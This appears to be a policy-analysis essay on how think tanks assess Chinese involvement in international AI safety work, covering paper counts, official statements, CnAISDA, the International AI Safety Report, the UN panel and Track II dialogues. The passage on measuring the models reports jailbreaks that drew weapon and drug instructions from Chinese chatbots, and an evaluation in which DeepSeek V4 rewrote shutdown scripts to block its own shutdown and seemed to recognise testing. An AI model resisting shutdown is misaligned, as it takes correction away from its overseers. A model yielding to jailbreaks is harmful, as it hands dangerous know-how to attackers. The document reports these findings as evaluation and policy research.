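# Think-Tank Analyses of Chinese Participation in International AI Safety Science

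## Who assesses Chinese AI safety work, and what they have found

AI safety science is research on what dangerous things advanced AI systems can do, how to test for them and how to prevent harm. Institutions in the United States and Britain have led much of it, but Chinese companies now build some of the world's strongest AI models, and Chinese universities publish a growing number of papers on the risks. Policy analysts therefore disagree about whether Chinese scientists should be full participants in international work on AI risk, writing the shared reviews of evidence and running tests with foreign colleagues. Supporters reason that a dangerous system in one country can do harm in every other. Sceptics doubt that what Chinese scientists say about safety binds Chinese companies or the Chinese state, and some worry that joint research would pass useful knowledge to a rival.

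Contact between the two sides includes Track I talks between governments, Track 1.5 talks that mix officials and outside experts, and Track II talks between experts who do not represent a government. An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that tests advanced AI and supports safety research. Britain and the United States founded theirs in 2023, and several countries' institutes formed a network a year later. China has a self-described counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) traced its origins in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*. There is also the International AI Safety Report, a recurring scientific review chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

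Six groups of analysts have done much of the work on Chinese participation.

| Group | Home | Main kinds of evidence | What its people also do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concordia AI | Beijing | Chinese policy documents, counts of papers, its own tests of models | Host safety forums, work for AI developers, contribute to the International AI Safety Report |
| Carnegie Endowment for International Peace | Washington | Chinese-language sources, fieldwork | Convene Track II talks, contribute to the International AI Safety Report |
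| RAND | Santa Monica, California | Technical and security analysis | Write with Oxford and with organisers of dialogues |
| Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) | Washington | Policy analysis | Host public events on the International AI Safety Report |
| Brookings Institution | Washington | Policy analysis, experience of its own talks | Hold Track II talks with Tsinghua University |
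| University of Oxford | Oxford | Publication data, technical analysis | Contribute to the International AI Safety Report |

These analysts often work together and take part in the work they study. The contributors to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* include Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, Scott Singer of Carnegie and Patricia Paskov of Oxford. In 2025 Paskov, then at RAND, and Singer co-wrote an Oxford-led paper on cooperation between rivals with, among others, Bengio and two people from the Safe AI Forum, a non-profit that organises meetings of Chinese and Western scientists. CSIS held a Washington seminar on the 2026 report, which Xu (2026) covered in *Experts examine AI's potential risks* for the Chinese state newspaper China Daily. Drawing on reporting by Politico, Maxwell (2026) writes in *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks of Advanced AI* that Concordia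 AI sent a delegation to OpenAI's headquarters in October 2026 to brief staff on China's approach to safety, and that Google DeepMind has joined discussions hosted by Concordia AI.

Such access gives the analysts knowledge that outsiders lack. It also means that agreement among Carnegie, RAND and Oxford may come from one circle of colleagues, so it should not count as three separate confirmations.

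### Counting Chinese safety papers

Much of what people outside China know about the size of Chinese safety research comes from Concordia AI, which Ng's *AI Policy in China* describes as a social enterprise working on AI safety and governance. Its series *State of AI Safety in China* began in October 2023 with an edition of about 160 pages. According to the executive summary, reproduced in the forum post *New report on the state of AI safety in China*, Concordia AI wrote it because foreigners had a limited understanding of what China thought and did about AI safety. In November, Brian Tse, Concordia AI's chief executive, gave copies to other guests at Britain's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The organisation also briefed Brookings and CSIS on it, so two of the six groups got some of their early information from a third.

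New editions followed in May 2024, 2025 and July 2026. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China: 2024 in Review* uses the same five headings as the first two editions: domestic governance, international governance, technical research, expert views and corporate governance. The technical research chapter includes numerical data.

For the second edition of *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), Concordia AI counted papers and preprints from April 2023 to May 2024 to which Chinese authors had contributed substantially. It included only work on frontier AI, meaning large general-purpose models and narrower systems in dangerous fields such as bioengineering, so it left out safety papers that experimented on small models. It also excluded military AI and work on AI security, the protection of AI systems from theft and attack, although the Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security.

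Concordia AI then took the last two or three names on each paper, since senior researchers are usually listed last. It counted a group as "key" if at least one of its researchers was among those names on three or more of the papers.

On this basis, Chinese researchers averaged nearly 15 frontier safety papers a month in the six months before the May 2024 edition, up from 6 a month in the seven months before that. The dataset therefore held about 130 papers. Alignment, or making AI systems behave as people intend, was the most common subject. Few papers covered interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, partly because much of that work uses smaller models, which the method excludes.

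The number of key groups fell from 13 to 11 over the same period, after Concordia AI raised the bar for inclusion. It removed five groups that had published too little since 2023, merged two at Tsinghua University that had the same leader, and added four. The lower total does not mean the field was shrinking, since its output more than doubled.

The later figures are much higher. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) gives the main results of the July 2026 edition: 57 papers in April 2026, up from around 36 in June 2025, and 28 key research groups, 20 of them at universities. Shanghai AI Lab, which has state backing, co-authored roughly one paper in ten. The rise from the 2024 baseline of 15 papers to 57 is too large to be explained by timing alone, but the nearly fourfold increase is only approximate. The baseline is a six-month average,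 while the 2025 and 2026 counts are for single months, which can vary a lot with conference deadlines.

The rising count of papers is decent evidence that a research community exists, is growing and sits mostly in universities. This answers an older worry that foreign scientists would find nobody in China to work with. But the count doesn't show whether safety's share of Chinese AI research has risen, since the whole field has grown. And as large models became the usual subject of study, more safety papers would have met the "frontier" test even if researchers' interest in safety had stayed the same. The count also doesn't show whether the work is good. Concordia AI tried to judge quality by the careers of senior authors, and found that 8 of the 11 groups in 2024 had a leader with either a best-paper award or nomination at a major conference or a place in a Stanford index of the most-cited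 scientists. It conceded that such measures are incomplete and lag behind events. They also reward past work, most of which had little to do with safety.

The count also leaves out funding and jobs. EconoTimes cites an October 2026 essay in the newsletter ChinaTalk, in which Nick Corvino argues that independent safety researchers in China have "basically no money" and few full-time posts open to them. Chinese philanthropy gives them little. Foreign non-profits must either register an office in China or work through a Chinese partner, and funds for temporary projects must pass through the partner's bank account. Corvino's explanation is consistent with 20 of the 28 groups being at universities, though nobody has measured how much money independent groups receive. If he is right, a foreign institution that wants to work with Chinese safety scientists will in practice work with universities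 and state-backed laboratories.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines who co-authors AI safety papers with researchers in the United States. China overtook Britain as the largest foreign partner in 2017 and has stayed in first place, in data that exclude the incomplete years 2023 and 2024. The great majority of American safety papers have no foreign co-author, so China leads only within a small share of the total. A paper with authors from several countries counts once for each country. The figures show that joint work between American and Chinese researchers was ordinary well before governments began to discuss it, but not whether it continued at the same rate after 2022, when the United States tightened its controls on chip exports to China and universities grew warier.

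### What Chinese scientists and officials say

In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024), Matt Sheehan, who co-directs Carnegie's China AI Initiative, tried to trace concern about AI safety from researchers, who do not set policy, up to China's leadership. He dates the first signs to around 2020. In 2021 Wen Gao, a laboratory director and dean at Peking University, co-wrote a paper on machines that improve themselves until they far surpass human abilities, and warned of catastrophe without countermeasures. The argument was familiar in the West, but Sheehan thought it notable because Gao is the only scientist to have led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body.

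After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, more senior figures spoke up, above all Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, a Turing Award winner and perhaps the most respected computer scientist in China. Official language changed too. In 2021 an expert committee under the science ministry had called for AI to remain "always under human control", and in October 2023 Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative used nearly the same words. In July 2024 the Party's Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy for years, called for oversight systems to ensure the safety of AI.

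Because *anquan* is ambiguous, Sheehan interpreted that last clause by its position in the document. It comes in a passage on public safety, after disaster relief, food and drug safety and biosecurity, while a separate section covers AI-generated content. He concluded that the Party meant large-scale physical dangers, not censorship. The official commentaries were less clear. One listed jobs and privacy but left out extreme risks, while an article in the People's Daily came much closer to Western concerns.

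Sheehan cautioned that China may have signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration on AI risks mainly to keep its place in international discussions, and that officials still liked to repeat that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security. He also argued that, compared with the United States, senior academics in China advise the government more directly and company executives shape the debate less. If so, scientists who take part in international work are one of the better routes by which its findings could reach Chinese policy.

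Xi attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai for the first time in July 2026. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter reported that in September China's AI regulator flagged the risk of loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. One contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* on Xi's speech, a Stanford project's collection of expert comments, thought it unclear whether such signals would lead to more technical safety research or only to tighter regulation of industry.

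*Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) reports that several American AI leaders called for slower AI development that same September, and that China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering". The two governments nonetheless agreed that month to hold a dialogue on "super intelligence" and to open a channel for reporting incidents. Lily Kuo's *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), a New York Times article carried by The Straits Times, found that warnings of an AI doomsday feel remote and Western to many people in China. Sheehan has since written with Sophie Zhuang on how China sees a slowdown. His 2024 evidence covered only concern about the risk, which has turned out to be separate from willingness to slow down because of it.

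The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry that helps write national AI standards, gives a more exact picture of official priorities. In November 2025 it published a 58-page report on AI safety, which Concordia AI summarised in *AI Safety in China #24* and the political scientist Jeffrey Ding covered in *ChinAI #343*, his newsletter of translations. CAICT ranked risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. It rated data leaks from chatbots a medium priority because it considered them likely but not very severe. It rated loss of control medium to low because it judged the risk extremely severe but unlikely in the near term and dependent on immature technology. It still recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

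That ranking makes it harder to build cooperation on a shared fear of runaway AI. CAICT also observed that foreign safety tests concentrate on extreme risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese tests concentrate on whether a model complies with domestic laws, policies and values. Its own experiments suggest that AI-written attack code is a more promising subject for cooperation. It tested 15 open-source coding models from three Chinese developers and found that people without expertise could get working attack code in 32.7% of attempts.

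### Measuring the words against the models

The China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and political language, thinks analysts have given the statements too much weight. Its *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) responded to Singer, who had seen a surprising consensus on catastrophic risks. It supported dialogue but warned that the Party's aims for AI constrain individual Chinese scientists and companies, and that some of what the state means by safety is unsafe by the standards of freer societies. Later in 2025, the project's Alex Colville made a sharper case in reply to a *Nature* article that praised China as the world leader in AI governance. He argued that China's regulations and promises, "amplified by well-connected groups" such as Concordia AI, should be weighed against safety failures that anyone can observe.

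In about five minutes, Colville and his colleagues used a simple jailbreak, a prompt that tricks a model into ignoring its safeguards, to get instructions for making fentanyl, anthrax and explosives from DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen-3-Max. The same jailbreak had worked on ChatGPT three years earlier, but OpenAI had since fixed the vulnerability, and it shut down the group's accounts after a single such prompt. Colville wrote that Chinese scientists may be sincere, but that nobody should assume the government shares their priorities or that they can oppose it. He differs most here from Sheehan, who treats elite scientists as a channel into policy. Colville suspects that their reputation abroad also serves the state's wish to sell its AI there.

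A handful of prompts on two chatbots is thin evidence about models, and it tells us little about how those systems compare with American ones across many kinds of attack. The standard Colville proposes is still a good one, and Concordia AI has gone some way towards meeting it. In late 2025 it opened a Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which scores leading models on misuse and loss of control using benchmarks and deliberate attacks. Concordia AI reported in *AI Safety in China* that safeguards against misuse improved in the first quarter of 2026, while safety on loss of control stagnated. In August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Both results reflect poorly on the industry, although the August update came a few weeks after the platform moved to a second version, and a change of version can shift an index by itself.

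A more detailed test, paid for by DeepSeek, followed in November. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) states that Concordia and DeepSeek agreed the fee in advance, whatever the outcome, and that DeepSeek could not review or veto the findings. The testers had access only to the model's public interface. They covered cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, manipulation and loss of control, and compared the model with its predecessor and with systems from Z.AI, Moonshot AI and OpenAI. Its dangerous capabilities were below those of the strongest models in all five areas. It could help a user find and exploit software flaws but could not on its own carry out a complete attack on a live target.

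The model's defences were its weak point, much as Colville had found with the earlier model. When attackers adapted their jailbreaks to the model's responses, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. External guardrails, or filters around the model, restored between 18 and 47 points. However, DeepSeek releases its models with open weights, so anyone can download one and run it without filters. The model also prevented its own shutdown by rewriting shutdown scripts in 40% of the relevant cases without guardrails, and in 12% with them. Concordia AI urged caution about such results because the model often showed signs of recognising that it was being tested.

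An organisation that only amplified official rhetoric would be unlikely to publish such findings about a paying client. But DeepSeek chose to commission the test, and no contract term can prevent a company that expects worse results from choosing not to. Few Chinese developers publish anything comparable. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) relays its findings from Reuters. Only 31 releases had a published safety result that matched the specific model, and nine of those had it by launch day. The companies disclosed nothing about safety for 813 of the models, although they may have run tests in private.

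## Chinese scientists in global risk reports and safety institutes

The case for including Chinese scientists in international reviews of AI risk rests partly on their expertise and partly on legitimacy, meaning that governments accept a report as a fair basis for action. If Beijing sees an assessment as a Western document, it can disregard the findings however good the science is.

*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) made this case in the most detail. The paper came out of a closed-door workshop that Carnegie and the Oxford Martin School's AI Governance Initiative held in July 2024. Its 24 authors included Singer of Carnegie, a RAND political scientist and Ng of Concordia AI, who had also helped write the interim edition of the report under discussion. They noted that not every author agreed with every point.

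### The case for two reports

Such a report should ideally involve many governments, appear quickly and meet a high scientific standard, but Pouget and colleagues argued that these aims conflict. Including more governments slows the work and widens the subject. A report limited to the dangers of the most advanced systems would frustrate countries that worry more about missing out on AI, a group in which they included China and France. If it also covered benefits, Britain and the United States might complain that it diluted the discussion of risk. Speed also conflicts with the usual standard of evidence, because researchers often publish important work without waiting for peer review and companies keep much of the newest data private.

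The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) illustrates the drawbacks of close government involvement. Representatives of 195 states approve its summaries line by line. That gives them a stake in the findings, but the process usually takes five to seven years, and critics have accused the panel of making its forecasts too optimistic for the sake of political compromise.

The authors therefore proposed two reports. The UN would produce a broad report over several years, following the IPCC's model, with governments helping to write it. Independent scientists would write a second report at least once a year, covering only the risks of advanced AI, and governments would do little more than endorse the questions. The scientists' report would provide technical depth that the UN could draw on, while the UN's report would bring political acceptance.

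Britain had launched the existing report with a mandate of only a year, so the independent report needed a permanent host. The authors set four criteria. The first two were competence and independence from any single government or company. Robustness meant that quarrels among members or funders would not distort the work. Global inclusiveness required, as "an absolute minimum", the countries most involved in developing and deploying advanced AI. They rated three candidates:

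| Possible host | Competence | Independence | Robustness | Global inclusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of AI safety institutes | Uncertain | Mixed | Strong | Weak |
| Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) | Strong | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
| International Science Council, a federation of scientific bodies | Uncertain | Strong | Mixed | Strong |

China is a major factor in the last column. The authors called China's inclusion "a crucial component of the report's success". The institute network had few members, most of them wealthy and on friendly terms, and it was unclear whether China would found an institute or whether the other members would admit it. The authors thought the OECD, with 38 mostly wealthy members, was unlikely to accept China as an equal partner. The science council did better because its membership is broad and does not depend on alliances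 between governments.

The authors called these ratings first impressions, and the ratings leave a conflict between inclusiveness and robustness unresolved. The network scored well on robustness largely because it was small and limited to technical work, which made serious disputes unlikely. Admitting China would have made it more inclusive but probably less robust.

### What governments built

None of the three candidates took over the independent report. Britain's institute, now called the AI Security Institute, still ran the report's secretariat in 2026 with Mila, a research institute in Quebec. But the division of labour that the 2024 paper proposed did emerge. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) narrowed the report's second edition to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and dropped subjects such as bias, privacy and copyright, partly to complement the UN's work.

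The UN departed further from the advice. Pouget and colleagues had warned that a UN process led only by scientists would lose the legitimacy that governments' involvement brings, but the General Assembly appointed a panel of 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity. While the UN was still drafting the plans, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) had suggested that a separate advisory council review the panel's annual report "to balance scientific independence with political legitimacy".

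The panel published its first report in July 2026 and presented it in Geneva at a meeting of all 193 member states. The report makes no policy recommendations and leaves out military AI, according to Mila. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a Brookings briefing with notes from a closed discussion, gives some support to the 2024 paper's worry about scope. In consultations before the Geneva meeting, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (helping countries to develop and use AI) first, while most other groups put safety first. Still, some participants in the Brookings discussion thought the panel's report had widened the UN's conversation to include safety and security, so the broad scope had not kept risk out of the discussion.

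### Who holds the Chinese seats

Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences represented China on the advisory panel for the interim edition, Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024). The two full editions, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025) and the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, list their contributors, including those from Chinese institutions.

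| Role | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| China's nominee on the Expert Advisory Panel | Zeng Yi | Zeng Yi |
| Senior adviser | Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, both of Tsinghua University | Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin |
| Writer | Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI; Leila Khalatbari of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology | Kwan Yee Ng |
| Company reviewer | Zhipu AI | None |

Panel members and senior advisers can comment on a draft but cannot veto it. The writing team decides which comments to use, and Bengio has final responsibility. Singer and colleagues described the 2025 edition as "overseen in part by three top Chinese scientists", which overstates their advisory role. Ng contributed more directly to the text, as one of about 30 writers in 2026, but she does not represent the state. After the loss of Zhipu AI, which builds large models, no Chinese developer reviewed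 the 2026 edition, although American and South Korean developers did. The writers therefore missed comments from Chinese companies whose models they were assessing.

Twenty-nine countries, including China but not the United States, nominated members of the 2026 panel, as did the European Union, the OECD and the UN. Commerce Department officials had held the American seat, and the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* notice still listed one in July 2025. Bengio has said that the United States commented on drafts of the 2026 edition but declined to back the final version. China's support is limited to nominating an adviser and keeping him on the panel, since the report carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of the governments backing it.

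The United Nations' *Panel Members* page lists Song Haitao and Wang Jian from China, neither of whom appears among the contributors to the safety report. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* (2026) describes Song as the head of an AI institute at Shanghai Jiao Tong University who has worked on national standards and argued for including poorer countries in AI governance. Wang founded Alibaba Cloud and directs Zhejiang Lab, which the provincial government set up. Concordia AI thought both leaned towards AI applications, capacity-building and institutions, although Wang signed a 2024 declaration urging cooperation on safety risks. Yao and Zeng, by contrast, have warned publicly that AI could wipe out humanity.

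That difference could reflect what Beijing wants from the UN, but members serve in a personal capacity, so their selection is weak evidence of government policy. In practice, the difference means that no Chinese scientist works on both reports. Pouget and colleagues had recommended that the two reports share experts, and several people do work on both, including Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel.

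### China's answer to the safety institutes

China attended the Bletchley and Seoul summits but was not a founding member of the institute network. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) recounts that the network's ten members first met in San Francisco in November 2024, and that individual Chinese experts joined some sessions. Some observers suspected that Chinese bureaucracy had been slow, others that the organisers wanted only like-minded governments. A third theory was that Chinese officials feared the embarrassment of founding an institute and then not being invited. DigiChina found no evidence that settled the matter.

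CnAISDA appeared three months later, at the Paris AI Action Summit. It is a coalition of eight existing institutions:

- Tsinghua University and Peking University
- the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation
- the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI)
- Shanghai AI Lab
- the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute
- CAICT, the think tank that ranked AI risks in 2025
- the China Center for Information Industry Development, which also sits under the industry ministry and has done little work on AI

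Singer and colleagues reconstructed the organisation's origins from dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language media reports and Party documents. They credit a small group of well-connected people. Yao provided scientific standing, and Xue Lan of Tsinghua advises the State Council, China's cabinet. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, became the organisation's public champion, although its website did not name her. Zeng was also involved. After Britain and the United States founded their institutes, several groups in Beijing and Shanghai seemed to compete to become the Chinese counterpart, and forming a coalition spared the government from choosing between them.

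The study concludes that the government backed CnAISDA mainly because it wanted to take part in international discussions. The organisation's design fits that explanation. Britain's institute started with £50 million a year, now has more than 100 staff, and tests models itself. The researchers found no dedicated staff or budget for CnAISDA, and its website was only in English. Its English name puts "safety" before "development", while its Chinese name reverses the order. Some member institutions do test models, but they did so before CnAISDA existed.

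Its founders nonetheless used a launch document to call for scientific agreement on red lines and for early-warning thresholds for AI systems that could threaten human survival. But they had few potential partners. The Trump administration had shifted its focus from safety to opportunity, members of Congress had proposed limits on joint AI research with China, and in March 2025 the Commerce Department put BAAI on its Entity List, which restricts trade in American technology. Singer and colleagues saw better prospects with Singapore, which had worked with BAAI to test AI systems for weaknesses, and with Britain, whose institute had approached Chinese organisations.

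The same three authors reassessed CnAISDA in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, published in AI Frontiers in October 2025. By then, an official of China's main economic planning agency had confirmed that the government backed the organisation. CnAISDA had also hosted panels at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where Chinese companies renewed a set of safety commitments under its name. DeepSeek, which had signed the first version, did not sign again. CnAISDA still had no staff or budget of its own, and the authors judged that it had done little of substance about risks that could spread beyond China.

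There is little sign of change in 2026. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, cites CnAISDA's website under the same name in April. The domestic work that some observers had hoped for went to other bodies. Concordia AI's newsletter reported that TC260, China's main standards committee for AI safety, formed a working group on the subject in March under Zhou Bowen, who directs Shanghai AI Lab and is also one of CnAISDA's listed leaders. A foreign institute that wants to influence how China tests its models may get further with TC260 than with CnAISDA, even though China created CnAISDA to talk to foreign institutes.

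At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name suits a country that wants to join for the technical work, but it doesn't change the political objections to China joining.

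### Whether a seat brings acceptance

Participation in an international panel does not guarantee a government's support, as the United States shows most clearly. An American official sat on the advisory panel of the International AI Safety Report in 2025, but the US government then declined to back the next edition. Two Americans sit on the UN panel, which the US government called "a significant overreach of the UN mandate and competence", as Concordia AI reported. A report can also influence law in a place that nominated no one to its panel. California had no seat, but its AI safety law, SB 53, draws on the International AI Safety Report, according to Tanner and colleagues.

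These cases are consistent with a weaker version of the argument, that excluding a government gives it an easy reason to reject the findings, though including it may not win its support. This is plausible for China, which objects to exclusive clubs and is building its own organisation. In July 2026, 29 countries, none of them Western, signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed.

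There is little evidence that the safety report has influenced Chinese policy. The best evidence comes from the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised, where participants said that the report's three categories of risk (misuse, malfunction and systemic risk) now appear in Chinese AI law. The notes don't identify the speakers or the law, and China has no comprehensive AI law, so the remark presumably refers to narrower rules or standards. Even if the remark is right, Chinese officials could have read the report without a Chinese scientist being on its panel.

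Singer and colleagues argue more broadly that taking part in international forums made AI safety a respectable subject in Chinese policy circles. They point to the safety commitments that 17 Chinese companies signed in December 2024, which closely follow those AI developers had made at the Seoul summit seven months earlier. The timing and wording make it very likely that the Chinese commitments borrowed from the Seoul ones. But in a later AI Frontiers article, they found that none of the Chinese signatories of the original Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, and compliance elsewhere was also uneven.

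Xu's China Daily article on the CSIS seminar quoted two of the report's writers and attributed no view on Chinese membership to CSIS. It mentioned China's support for the report and highlighted the report's passages on China's own safety framework and company commitments. China Daily publishes in English for readers abroad, so the article is better evidence of the image China wants to project than of what its regulators accept.

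A harder test of China's acceptance would be a finding that goes against its interests. Chinese companies lead in open-weight models. The 2026 edition warns that developers cannot recall such models once they release them and that users can remove the safeguards more easily. When Fu announced CnAISDA, she disagreed with Bengio on this subject, arguing that openness makes problems easier to find. Concordia AI reported that two legal scholars at Tongji University have since proposed a national centre to assess the risks of open models. If Chinese regulators restricted the release of a dangerous model and cited the report, that would be good evidence of acceptance. Zeng could also provide some evidence, since the UK government expects panel members to promote the findings at home. A record of which ministries he briefed, and of any rules that changed afterwards, would help separate the effect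 of his seat on the panel from that of the published text.

Acceptance could also come through testing. At the first meeting of the TC260 working group, on 31 March 2026, Zhou called for China to explore mutual recognition of evaluation results with other countries. A regulator would then accept a foreign laboratory's test without repeating it. The countries would first have to agree on which dangers to test for, which methods to use and which laboratories to trust.

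Chinese and Western testers have moved somewhat closer on the first two points. Shanghai AI Lab has used software from Britain's institute to run risk tests. In February CAICT added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to a benchmark that had focused mainly on content and conventional security. The tests it announced for the first half of 2026, however, covered only some of the new categories. In July CAICT invited organisations worldwide to pool their methods and resources for evaluating models. The accounts of Zhou's remarks and the expanded benchmark come from Concordia AI, which has an interest in this work because it wrote a risk framework with his laboratory.

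Governments are much further from trusting each other's laboratories. Mutual recognition of test results would be a bigger commitment than a seat on a panel, because officials would have to rely on a foreign result when deciding whether a model was safe to release. Zhou proposed only that China explore possible mechanisms, and he did not speak for the regulators who would have to accept the results.

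## What unofficial dialogues with Chinese experts have achieved

Like Zhou, people who take part in Track II talks can suggest things to their governments but cannot commit them to anything. In its May 2024 edition, Concordia AI counted eight Track 1.5 or Track II dialogues on AI between China and Western countries since 2022, two of which focused on frontier AI. Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat and a fellow at the research centre GovAI, wrote in ChinaTalk in September 2026 that Concordia AI's count had reached 12. The two figures may not be comparable, because Kimmel calls all 12 Track II while the earlier count included Track 1.5.

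The number of dialogues is evidence only that people are meeting. The dialogues' effects on governments are much harder to establish than some of their other results, such as joint statements, which are easy to document.

### Brookings and Tsinghua

Brookings and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) have held talks on AI and national security since 2019. Two private foundations, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, paid for the talks, according to *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*, a China Focus article from the University of California San Diego. The talks' most tangible product is a glossary that sets American and Chinese definitions of AI terms side by side, which the participants published in August 2024 and updated in January 2026. It could prevent some misunderstandings over ambiguous words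 such as *anquan* without requiring either government to adopt the other's definitions.

The dialogue has also produced working relationships. R. David Edelman, one of the American participants, shared a stage with his Chinese counterpart, Xiao Qian of CISS, at a UN conference in Geneva in 2026. Edelman and Ryan Hass of Brookings, both former US officials, discussed the dialogue in the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026). Edelman said the dialogue rested on mutual interest rather than trust. Both countries worry that terrorists or criminals will use AI for biological or cyber attacks, and that AI could draw the two into a war neither wants.

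Edelman also argued that serving officials have no time for "100-hour dialogues" and long studies, so outsiders can explore ideas for them while governments keep "total deniability". Hass described progress as "very jagged", with some meetings that seem to achieve nothing followed by a sudden advance.

Neither man named a policy that the dialogue had changed. It may still have changed one, since an official who borrows an idea from deniable talks has good reason not to mention its source. But deniability also leaves outsiders with little evidence beyond the participants' word. Hass's account of uneven progress is also hard to test, because a believer can explain any unproductive stretch as the wait before the next advance.

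### The scientists' statements

The Safe AI Forum convenes the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which bring together senior scientists from China and the West. It had held five sessions by the time of the China Focus article. According to Asia Society's briefing *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the 2026 government talks began, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin have signed IDAIS statements alongside Western scientists. Both are also senior advisers to the International AI Safety Report.

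*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) describes the first two statements. At Ditchley Park in England in 2023, the scientists called for coordinated global action on AI risks. In Beijing the next year, they set specific red lines, including AI systems copying themselves autonomously or deceiving regulators. Another statement followed in Venice later in 2024.

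The scientists' demands in Beijing were easier to check than their earlier call at Ditchley for "coordinated global action", because a laboratory can test whether a model is able to copy itself to another computer.

The call for red lines seems to have spread beyond IDAIS. Yao also helped found CnAISDA, whose launch document repeated the call. This is better evidence of influence than anything Hass and Edelman offered, because the Chinese government backs CnAISDA. Still, Yao may have held the same views without IDAIS, and CnAISDA has little power over Chinese developers.

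Chinese regulators seem less receptive. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of the World AI Conference in Shanghai, found them still focused mainly on information security and political content. It judged that proposals about loss of control were unlikely to gain support, and that joint work against people who misuse AI for cyber, biological or chemical attacks had better prospects. Both of the red lines above concern loss of control, so the scientists have agreed on points their governments are least likely to accept.

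### Geneva and the nuclear agreement

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Analysts disagree about whether the Geneva talks led to the Lima statement.

Concordia AI's newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026) states that the Geneva talks "produced" the nuclear agreement, but doesn't explain how. Hass, by contrast, called the talks "shambolic" and diplomatically unprepared. Singer wrote for Carnegie in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026) that the talks failed to deliver meaningful progress.

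Singer blames a mismatch in which the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign-policy experts who wanted relief from export controls. The Asia Society briefing agrees about the Chinese side but describes the whole meeting as short of technical expertise. It notes that a National Security Council director for technology and a State Department envoy for emerging technology led the American delegation, and that the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese one. The two accounts may differ over whether an official who knows technology policy but cannot test a model counts as a technical expert.

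Hass and Concordia AI could both be right, since a badly prepared meeting can still lead to something useful. However, the nuclear agreement was a short statement of principle between two leaders, and their diplomats had six months after Geneva to settle it through other channels. The order of events alone therefore doesn't show that the Geneva talks contributed to the agreement.

The case that Track II dialogues contributed is even weaker. Experts from Brookings and Tsinghua had been discussing AI and national security for five years before Lima, so the subject and timing fit. But Hass and Edelman did not claim credit for the agreement in their podcast, and Concordia AI, Singer and the Asia Society do not trace it to unofficial talks either. Good evidence would be an official's testimony, or a paper from one of the dialogues that predates the agreement and has similar wording.

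Influence in the other direction is easier to see. In May 2026 Sun Chenghao, also of CISS, proposed extending the nuclear agreement to Britain, France and Russia and adding detailed methods for assessing risk. He thought a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems was unrealistic and suggested China and the United States agree on red lines instead.

### Two attempts to find workable topics

Siddiqui and colleagues looked for common ground between China and the United States in documents written for domestic audiences. They collected 44 documents in April 2024, 30 Chinese and 14 American, and read them in the original languages. The set included laws, standards and company papers but left out international declarations, which governments may write to please foreigners. The researchers extracted 430 passages and labelled each by the risk or governance method it discussed. They then rated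 the overlap on each subject as strong, moderate or weak.

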